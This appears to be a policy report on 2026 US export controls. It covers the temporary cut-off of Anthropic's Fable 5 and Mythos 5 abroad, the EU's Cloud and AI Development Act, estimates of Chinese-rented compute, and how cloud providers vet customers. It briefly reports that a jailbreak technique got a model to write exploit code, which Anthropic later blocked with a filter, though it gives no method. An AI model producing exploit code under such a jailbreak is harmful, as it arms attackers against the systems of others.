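These legal doubts give foreign customers little protection, since Anthropic complied within hours and a lawsuit can take months or years. The departments that review licence applications also don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler also said companies now knew that if they did not cooperate voluntarily before a release, BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

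### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at an approved American company but not at a French power company.

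Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Some of Anthropic's international partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

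The jailbreak may not have justified any of this. Anthropic tested eight other models, including several of its own older ones and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reports that all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later considered the document that caused the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same abilities.

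### What allies made of it

The British MP Al Carns said that his country's hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected similar reactions from Finland and Germany.

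Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few hospitals could have come to depend on it. Customers could also switch to Anthropic's older models or to another company's. The immediate damage was probably small, apart from the time that security teams lost with the best tool available. Allies worried more about how easily it had happened. One official had signed a letter without consulting them, and the product had disappeared from every country the same day.

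Christakis rejects the common description of the order as a "kill switch" against Europe, since Americans lost the models too. He is probably right that the order was not aimed at Europe, but an accidental cut-off may be harder for an ally to prevent than a deliberate one. Good relations with Washington can reduce the risk of deliberate punishment, but they would not have helped in June, when the dispute was between American officials and an American company.

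Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school whom Nolan interviewed, expects such controls to increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence over the longer term. Supporters of lock-in face the same problem with Chinese developers, although allies were not the customers Washington was worried about.

### Earlier interruptions

The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) gives two earlier examples of US policy interrupting digital services abroad. In October 2019 Adobe, which makes design and document software, moved to suspend its services in Venezuela after an executive order from President Trump. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has had no access to American digital services since the United States imposed sanctions on him in 2025.

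Sanctions caused both interruptions, and a bank in Lyon could reasonably have concluded that they posed no threat to it. Guillou's case should still worry European governments, because Washington punished a citizen of one allied country for his official work at a court in another.

The council, which advises the French government, does not expect a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software and cloud hosting, but it thinks the risk is real and can take smaller forms, as it did for Guillou. It also warns that hosting American services in French data centres would not prevent a cut-off, although doing so might give France some bargaining power.

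### The European Union's proposal

Nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed a law to make Europe less dependent on foreign cloud providers. The Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) says three non-EU hyperscalers control more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to about 15 per cent in 2022 and has stayed there since.

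The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to grade cloud services on four "assurance levels" by how well they resist foreign control. The table combines the requirements and expected shares in Digital Magazin's *Cloud* with the outlines in Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* and Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

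| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has an establishment in the EU and keeps customers' data there | 70% |
| 2 | No country outside the EU can shut the service down remotely | 20% |
| 3 | Europeans own, control and staff the service | 9% |
| 4 | The provider knows and controls its whole supply chain, free of foreign interference | About 1% |

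Public bodies would have to buy services that meet at least level 1. Each member state would assess which public activities need more protection, and those activities could use only services at the level it set. Providers could certify themselves for level 1, but outside auditors would check the other three levels. A provider with no level could still sell to private customers in Europe.

Level 3 has an exception. Article 18 would let the Commission approve particular foreign countries, and providers controlled from those countries could then qualify if they met further conditions (Agence Europe, *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*). Whether American companies could qualify this way is one of the main open questions about the proposal.

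Some Europeans consider the plan too weak. The Commission estimates that about 90 per cent of government data would be at levels 1 and 2, where foreign ownership does not disqualify a provider. Nolan reports that Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads the EuroStack campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened its plans for buying European under pressure from Washington.

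At the higher levels, American companies have the opposite complaint. According to William Fry's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*, the level a provider can reach depends less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home country. An American company cannot fix that with better software. This is hard on a provider that has never failed a customer, but the June order gives Europeans a reason to judge providers this way. Foreign users lost access because Anthropic had to obey the US Commerce Department, not because of its engineering.

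### What has happened to it since

The proposal is not yet law. The two members of the European Parliament responsible for it, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report in November. Van Lanschot said of Europe's critical systems that "someone else can switch it off", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Both want common standards and accredited auditors, because they fear providers will seek out the most lenient country and some services will be sovereign in name only.

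Solier and van Lanschot's most important change would require private companies in critical industries such as energy, banking and health to assess their dependence on foreign clouds, which the Commission would leave voluntary. These companies would have to use higher levels for critical activities that need them, but not for everything else they do. Organisations would have six months to leave a service that failed to meet their required level. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, the draft also has a common list of which activities need which level, with tax and social-security records at level 3 and classified information at level 4.

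These are recommendations, and Parliament has not adopted a final position. The Council, which represents member governments, has removed defence and national security from its draft. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for adoption. As of December 2026, no European ministry has to meet any of the four levels, although many have started asking providers about them.

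### "Sovereign" clouds from American companies

American providers have responded by offering European customers more separation from the United States. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud stores customers' data only in Europe and runs separately from Amazon's other regions. Microsoft and Google make similar promises, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*.

These services can protect customers from some practical problems. If a cloud region in Germany has its own staff and systems, a fault in Virginia is less likely to take it down. But the owner is still an American company, and under the CLOUD Act, US law-enforcement agencies can demand data that an American provider holds, even on servers abroad. Digital Magazin reports that the University of Cologne, in a legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry, confirmed that this applies to European data centres.

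A customer can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key, so the provider has nothing readable to hand over. Encryption does not stop the provider from closing the account, and it protects AI work less, because a computer normally has to decrypt data to train on it.

American companies could probably meet level 1 easily. Level 2 would be harder, because they would have to show that the US government could not make them shut the service down. Maisto, an analyst quoted by longform.social, thinks they could still win contracts at level 3 through joint ventures with European providers. The European partner would own and run the service and use the American company's software under licence. An order to the American company would not shut down such a service immediately, but it could stop the software's security updates.

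### Local clouds and what they leave out

Other customers are moving to European-owned providers. According to ITPro, the research firm Gartner estimates that a fifth of European workloads are shifting to local clouds and that spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure in the region will triple between 2025 and 2027. In April the European Commission gave its own cloud contracts to four consortia made up mainly of European providers. France, Germany and the Netherlands have begun to remove Microsoft from public-sector systems.

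Using a locally owned provider does not remove every American part of a cloud AI service. The service depends on chips, a company that operates them, the software that runs the machines and the AI model. The table shows what each remedy does for a European customer.

| Remedy | Chips | Cloud operation | Software | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American provider's data centre in Europe | American | American | American | Usually American |
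| American provider's sovereign cloud | American | European site, American parent | American | Usually American |
| European-run cloud with licensed American software | American | European | American | Customer's choice |
| European cloud with open-source software | American | European | Mostly independent | Customer's choice |
| The same cloud running a downloaded open-weight model | American | European | Mostly independent | Independent |
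| Advanced chips designed and made in Europe | European, if the EU can build them | No change | No change | No change |

The chips are American in every row of the table except the last. The EU produces less than 10 per cent of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). The Commission has proposed a second Chips Act to support design and manufacturing in Europe, but factories take years to build. Until they are built, a Dutch or French cloud company that buys from Nvidia has to follow the November rule like any other buyer. If negotiators applied level 4 to the chips, no European provider could currently offer large-scale AI at that level.

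American companies also dominate almost every major kind of software, according to a study cited in the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, can replace much of what runs a data centre. Nvidia's CUDA tools are harder to replace for anyone still using Nvidia's chips.

Open-weight models give customers the most protection, because the developer cannot delete a copy they have already downloaded. Customers can keep using that copy even if later versions never arrive, but it will fall behind as newer models come out. The French AI and Digital Council counts reliance on Chinese models as a vulnerability as well, so it does not see free downloads from China as a full solution.

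### How quickly each dependence hurts

Some of these dependences are more urgent than others. A company that sells access to a model can cut off a customer within hours, and so can a cloud provider. When a software company stops sending updates, the customer's systems usually keep running but become less secure over the following months. An operator that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones, which may work for several years, although BIS has also begun to restrict what foreign data centres do with chips they have already installed.

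Customers can therefore protect themselves against the fastest risks first, at fairly low cost. A company that kept a second model ready from a different developer, even an American one, could have got through the June order with little trouble. Keeping copies of data and software with a second cloud provider costs more, but it protects against a closed account. Replacing American chips would cost far more than either, and it protects against the risk that would take effect most slowly.

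The June order is thus good evidence for having a backup, but weaker evidence for building everything in Europe. A much broader order, such as one barring all American providers from serving a country, would make every American backup useless at once. No US ally has faced such an order.

### What leaving would cost

American providers became dominant in Europe largely because they offered more services on a larger scale, and customers who leave them lose some of those advantages. The gap between American and European companies is especially wide for frontier models. Mistral, a French company, is Europe's leading developer, but its models lag behind the best American ones. In June it was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of $23 billion, while investors had just valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September that Europe did not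 have to develop frontier technology itself to gain the most value from it, and that it should use its industrial data to build specialised models instead.

That may be a sensible use of limited money, but it leaves Europe dependent on others for the models that caused the June dispute. Christakis warns against giving up American models out of anger. Banks, hospitals and power companies need the best available tools to find weaknesses in their software before attackers do, and they would immediately be worse off without American models.

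Europe is also short of computing capacity. The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI figure quoted by Nolan, and high energy prices have slowed construction in Europe. In July the Commission invited bids for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for which it hopes to raise €20 billion in public and private money. techUK, which represents British technology companies, warns that a six-month deadline for leaving foreign clouds would create more demand than European providers could meet.

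The Commission's highest estimate of the total cost of its proposal is €18 billion. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, puts the cost at €115 billion over ten years, according to ITPro. The think tank attributes 69 per cent of this to redesigning and rewriting software that companies built for American clouds. Private companies would bear up to €80 billion, assuming the rules spread beyond the public sector.

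A trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for the higher estimate. The estimate's assumption about private companies has looked less speculative since November, when Solier and van Lanschot proposed extending the rules to some of them. The expense it identifies is real, because moving to another cloud requires programmers to replace each service that works only with the old provider, such as its database or AI tools, and then retest the whole system.

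Over ten years, €115 billion comes to about €26 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people, and €18 billion to about €4. Whether that is worth paying depends on how likely a serious cut-off is and how much damage it would do. If, for illustration, the chance of one over the decade is 10 per cent, independence would have to prevent €1.15 trillion of damage to justify the higher cost, which is around 6 per cent of the EU's yearly output. It would have to prevent €180 billion to justify the lower cost.

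This calculation leaves out some benefits. Part of the money would go to European companies and might help them grow, and a government that can leave American providers has more bargaining power even if it stays. The calculation also assumes that the whole €115 billion buys protection, even though all the services would still run on American chips. Ministries could get much of the benefit for less by moving only the systems they could not do without for a week, which is roughly what the Commission intends with its upper levels.

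Smaller models would also lower the cost. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggests that Europe build models that need less computing and electricity, and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points in ability is worth an all-out race. She is probably right for tasks such as summarising documents or answering routine questions. But a small difference can matter more in cybersecurity, because an attacker may need only one weakness that the defender's model missed.

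Another way to share the cost is to build with other countries. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The EU's own proposal could hinder this, because it would shut British providers out of the most sensitive European contracts, along with American ones, unless the Commission approves the United Kingdom under Article 18. techUK, an industry lobby that wants an exemption, estimates that losing European public contracts at levels 3 and 4 would cost the British economy about £20 billion to £22 billion over five years.

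## How much compute Chinese companies rent, and what losing it would do

Cutting off Chinese customers will slow them only if they rent a lot of computing power and can't easily replace it. Nobody has published how much they rent. Outside estimates run from 670,000 H100-equivalents to 9 million, but the top figure is only a ceiling, and most estimates made in 2026 are close to 1 million. A million is probably between a fifth and a quarter of the computing power Chinese companies can use. The share varies widely between developers.

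### The known deals

Tan reports that INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, trains AI for finance and science. If the chips are B200s, they have about as much computing power as 5,200 H100s. Tencent's $1.2 billion contract with the Japanese provider Datasection covers 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. Together the two deals come to only about 6 per cent of the lowest estimate of Chinese rentals.

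Much more of the capacity is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used Epoch AI's data to track sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Sites with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October. Three Johor sites account for about 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants.

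A company called DayOne runs two of those three sites. It gets 69 per cent of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with "a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't show how many chips ByteDance uses or what it uses them for.

Chinese companies wanted more compute than they were renting. In early November, after US officials raised concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without a decision. Those chips would have roughly equalled all the compute Chinese companies were renting.

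There is less evidence about Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Even if Moonshot did use chips there, renting them was probably legal at the time. A person who knows the company's operations has since told Reuters that it rents computing power for training and prefers overseas providers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times).

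### How the estimates work

To set her upper limit, King first removed sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which left 16 million H100-equivalents that she attributes to cloud providers. She then subtracted the chips that American frontier labs use, which left 11 million. After sorting through the buyers that Epoch AI had labelled "Other", she estimated that about 9 million were available to rent.

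Chinese companies could be renting 9 million only if no one else rented any. King's lower figure of 670,000 comes from journalists' reports of particular deals, and she thinks the true number is probably close to it if those reports are accurate. The figure could be too low, because some deals never become public, or too high, if it includes data centres that were still under construction.

Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk in April 2026, also started with known projects. It gave each one a range of possible sizes and added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. It then used a Monte Carlo simulation, which picked random values from the ranges and added them up 200,000 times. The median total was 1.03 million H100-equivalents. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance.

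Zakaria also counted chips inside China and reached a total of about 2.8 million, which a companion article rounds to 2.7 million. In that article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power China needs:

1. Chatbots, business software, video recommendations, surveillance and other uses need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running all the time.
2. Chips in service are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so these uses need about 431,000 chips.
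3. Training needs another 128,000 or so, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Only about 20 per cent of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, because others are in transit, waiting for installation or idle. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

The agreement between the two totals is weak evidence that either is right. Corvino's answer would be 5.6 million if 10 per cent of the chips were in use and 1.9 million if 30 per cent were, so it could have matched almost any plausible count. He also seems to allow for idle chips twice, in the second step and again in the fourth. On average, about 271,000 chips would be working at any moment, including those used for training, and dividing that by 0.2 gives only 1.4 million. His method also can't show how many of the chips are rented.

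### Rented chips beside China's other supplies

Smuggling is almost as hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI started with the nearly 300,000 that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, then adjusted for undetected cases and for chips that may never have reached China. It combined the result with an estimate based on the number of Chinese dealers and their sales.

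The most recent totals come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. Its October study put China's compute supply at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including 1 million rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report. Before BIS issued its rule, IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented.

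All the figures in the table are in H100-equivalents.

| What the estimate covers | Source | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | King | May 2026 | 670,000 | Up to 9 million |
| Rented | ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Rented | IFP, in ServerNews | October 2026 | 1 million | Not given |
| Rented, suitable for frontier training | ChinaTalk | November 2026 | 1.2 million | Not given |
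| Smuggled | ChinaTalk | End of 2025 | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Smuggled | Epoch AI | End of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Legally imported | ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Total, from counting chips | ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |
| Total, from estimating need | ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.9–5.6 million |
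| Total | IFP, in ServerNews | October 2026 | 4.6 million | Not given |

The four estimates of rented chips largely cover the same chips, so they can't be added together. The same is true of the two smuggling estimates, and each total already includes rentals. Some chips could also be both smuggled and rented. Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company under criminal investigation, had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Some may have gone to China, while others may be in data centres elsewhere that serve Chinese customers.

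Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's compute, because the sellers are public companies. But counting in H100-equivalents undervalues the H20, one of the main legally imported chips. Nvidia built it for China with about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, and according to ChinaTalk it may run trained models better than an H100. Counting this way may also overvalue China's own chips, because outsiders have not confirmed that they perform as advertised.

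Rentals made up more than a third of the total in ChinaTalk's April count but only about a fifth in its November count. The share fell because ChinaTalk had built a new model with a much larger total, which seems to be about 6 million. The number of rented chips did not fall.

### What 750 chips can train

The November rule requires a licence once Chinese and other listed companies can use slightly more than 750 H100s at a foreign data centre. At 16-bit precision, an H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In practice, large training runs often achieve about 40 per cent of that. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so 750 chips could perform:

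750 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, but Epoch AI has estimated it at about 2.1 × 10²⁵, nine times as much. The table shows the same calculation for the two best-documented rentals, assuming all the chips are B200s and work on a single model.

| Chips used for 90 days | Operations | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | One-ninth |
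| INF Tech's 2,300 B200s | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | About three-quarters |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Five times |

Frontier models have become much larger since GPT-4 came out in 2023. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the rate above, 750 H100s would take more than 50 years to perform that many. INF Tech's chips would take almost eight years, and Tencent's a little over one.

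Tan doubts that individual Chinese customers rent enough computing power to train frontier models. INF Tech's case supports him, but Tencent's one contract provided enough to train a model well beyond GPT-4 in a few months.

A developer just below the BIS limit could still train a useful model, though not one at the frontier. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed. A cluster of 750 H800s could do the same work in about five months, or nearly eight if Corvino is right that the true figure was probably 1.5 times as high.

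### Months of delay

Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they include Nvidia's newest models and are often in large clusters. The time data takes to travel between countries should matter little, since a developer can upload its data beforehand and the chips then mostly communicate with each other inside the data centre. ChinaTalk cited this delay in April when it doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, but by November it was treating rented clusters as about a third of the Chinese compute suitable for frontier training. It also cited an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled, for six leading models.

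ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much it delays Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of compute. Its model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. The delay at the end of 2028 grows by slightly more than a month for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops. A six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would therefore require stopping a little over half of the rented compute.

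A six-month delay in getting chips may set Chinese models back by less than six months. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's training compute, which on its own would put American models about 13 months ahead. Heffernan reports that IFP puts the actual lead at about 6.5 months, because Chinese developers close roughly half the gap by distilling American models.

As a rough calculation from these figures, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same delay, each adds a little over three months. Losing a third of China's frontier training compute would make the advantage 1.5 times as large and add about two months, though distillation might reduce that to one. The calculation treats Chinese developers as if they pooled their chips, so it is a poor guide to the delay for a company that loses most of its own supply.

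*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, models a wider crackdown. It estimates that if Washington firmly enforced the rental rule, stopped smuggling and withdrew its permission for H200 sales to China, the United States would have 12 times the compute available to Chinese companies in 2027, instead of 6 times. By the reasoning above, that would add about three months to the American lead, before accounting for distillation.

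Whether a delay of a few months matters depends partly on what AI can do by then. According to Rhodium Group, the central dispute is whether AI systems able to build their own successors would give the first country to get them a decisive lead. If so, even a two-month delay could matter a lot. If the effects of these systems spread gradually, Chinese developers could catch up, and the delay would matter less.

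### Which developers lose most

Moonshot appears to have the most to lose. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If it loses all its overseas compute, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, according to a Reuters source quoted in The Business Times. The same person thought Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027 and said that computing power available in China could not make up the shortfall.

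Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One source said that American safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model and that the rule could now push its release into 2027. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain all of the delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation quickly slows the refinement of existing models, while losing rented chips mainly hurts the long training runs behind new flagship models.

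Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, according to Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy. But Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, and they have priority for the best Chinese ones, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek are unprofitable and need regular releases to attract investment, so a year's delay could mean running out of money. The rule may therefore leave China with fewer independent laboratories, even if its best model falls only slightly further behind.

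Tencent's president, Martin Lau, still said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. He expected delays to the next versions of Tencent's models.

### Serving users at home and abroad

In Corvino's estimate, about three-quarters of the chips in service run finished models for users. Losing rented chips should hurt this work less than training, because a developer can divide it among smaller clusters and use older hardware such as the H20. But both kinds of work use the same machines. After Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions while it added more, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. If Moonshot also has to train its next model in China, it will have fewer chips left for customers.

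ByteDance may lose less than its large presence in Johor suggests, because the rule exempts recommendation work such as choosing the next video for a TikTok user. The export-control expert Chris McGuire warned on ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad reading of the exemption could make it "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". BIS would have to find out whether chips that ByteDance declared for recommendations were also training a chatbot.

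Chinese companies also rent chips abroad to serve foreign customers. Alibaba has warned that the rule could affect its plans for overseas data centres. If Alibaba rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to run a chatbot for a Brazilian retailer, the data centre needs a licence because Alibaba is Chinese.

The retailer could instead download one of Alibaba's open-weight models and run it on chips rented from an American provider. No Chinese company would then be using the chips, so the rule would not apply. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A cut-off could therefore cost Alibaba cloud sales without doing much to reduce foreign use of its models.

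### What has happened since 19 November

Within days, banks and funds slowed or paused financing for Asian data centres that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. Four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though there were no reports of cancelled deals. The region now has more computing capacity than it can rent out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

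Moonshot has stepped up its search for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The rule applies in Europe too, so Moonshot would need a provider that could get a licence, or several unconnected ones that each stayed below the limit. A Chinese consultant told Hindustan Times that middlemen might also lease chips in Japan or Kazakhstan for Chinese companies. Renting inside the United States remains the simplest legal alternative, but there is no public evidence yet that Chinese developers are doing so in large numbers.

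Buying chips has also become harder. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, and Beijing had already been effectively blocking them. Many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, and China could ease the shortage by letting them in. Alibaba expects to train more of its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head.

Beijing has called the rule "economic coercion". BIS issued guidance on 1 December confirming its February deadline for operators already serving Chinese companies. Commerce also put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List. ChinaTalk still doubts that the department will enforce the rule firmly, partly because President Trump pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang a week after the rule came out.

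### What would settle the range

Cloud providers could largely determine from their billing records how much compute Chinese companies rent. A regulator would need the number, type and location of the chips used by each customer with a Chinese ultimate parent, and the hours of use. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say. The identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have made these records easier to compile, but would not have covered the smaller non-American providers in Southeast Asia.

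The February deadline should give BIS better figures for data centres abroad, because operators that want to keep large Chinese customers will have to apply for licences. BIS will learn less about operators that stay below the limit or use the exemption for recommendation systems. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Analysts could use those figures to check how much of the planned capacity in Johor is running, but they would still have to work out who was using it.

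The largest remaining gap would be rentals inside the United States, which the rule doesn't cover. A total would also need to separate training from other work, because 50,000 chips in a single training cluster could add far more to China's ability to build frontier models than a million chips used to recommend videos.

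## Whether providers can tell who is renting and why

A provider can measure almost exactly how much computing a customer uses, and with some effort it can establish which company signed the contract. It is much harder to find out who ultimately controls that company, whether someone else is using the machines, and what the work is for. This makes rules based on the amount of computing the easiest to enforce and exceptions based on its purpose the hardest.

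Suppose a Singapore company wants to rent 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre for a year. At $2 per chip per hour, the order is worth $17.5 million. If the company turns out to have a Chinese parent, the order alone would put the data centre over the limit in the November rule.

### Identity and ownership

The provider first has to establish that the company exists and that the person placing the order has authority to sign for it. Providers already collect customers' names, billing addresses, bank details, tax numbers and the IP addresses they log in from, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this. A government company register is better evidence and costs little to search. But a registered company with a bank account may still be a shell, a company with no real business of its own that exists to hold assets or hide an owner.

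A provider renting 1,000 chips to a single customer has time to check who the customer is and why they want the chips, because it can withhold the login keys until it is satisfied. Anthropic, by contrast, had to screen every user of two models by nationality at once in June 2026.

Next, the operator has to find the customer's ultimate parent. Customer forms like Edgevana's cover anyone who owns 25 per cent or more, so five investors with 20 per cent each would not appear. A listed shareholder may also be holding the shares for someone else. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing enhanced due diligence from banks, which use it to investigate risky customers more closely. It can include paying for an intelligence report on the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company.

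If such a report cost $50,000, for illustration, it would add 0.3 per cent to the price of this order, but 29 per cent to the $175,000 price of renting ten H100s for a year. The operator can't ignore small customers, because they count towards the site's combined limit. But ten H100s are only about 1 per cent of that limit, so an operator could use cheaper checks for small accounts and stay well below the limit in case it has misjudged a few.

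### Location, volume and resale

A cloud operator knows where its own machines are, but the company that sold them may not. The share of Nvidia's revenue from customers with Singapore billing addresses rose from 8 to 22 per cent after the US controls began, according to a JPMorgan report described by NDTV Profit, but a billing address reveals little about where a chip ends up. In 2025 Singapore investigated whether Dell and Super Micro servers shipped to Malaysia contained Nvidia chips barred from China, after arrests over alleged deception in buying them, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore scrutinises exports to Malaysia of China-banned Nvidia chips*.

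The customer's location is less useful because the November rule depends on where a company and its parent are headquartered. A login from Shanghai is a reason to ask questions, but a login from Singapore is very weak evidence that the company and its parent are headquartered outside China.

The amount of computing a customer uses is the most reliable evidence a provider has of what the customer is doing. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it highly difficult or impossible to alter the billing records, which show what hardware they used and for how long. Providers can also use these records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. At the rate Meta achieved with Llama 3 405B, 1,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, so a model trained on them for a year could not have used more than that. The provider can work this out without looking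 at any code, at almost no extra cost.

But each operator sees only its own bills. If the Singapore company has placed similar orders with four other operators, none of them knows the total. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that a training run divided among providers will be hard to detect unless they share information, and that newer training methods make it more feasible to divide a run this way. A regulator could add up the orders if every operator reported its customers and identified the same ultimate parent. Under the November rule, operators below the limit generally do not need a licence, so BIS may never receive the records it would need to compare.

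The Singapore company may also be a cloud provider that plans to sublet the machines. The Malaysian operator would then have one customer on record and no direct contact with the people using its chips. It can forbid subletting, or demand a list of the reseller's customers and the right to audit the reseller. Resellers have a commercial reason to resist sharing the list, since the operator could use it to approach their customers directly. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024) explains that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to check their customers' beneficial owners too.

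### The Megaspeed investigation

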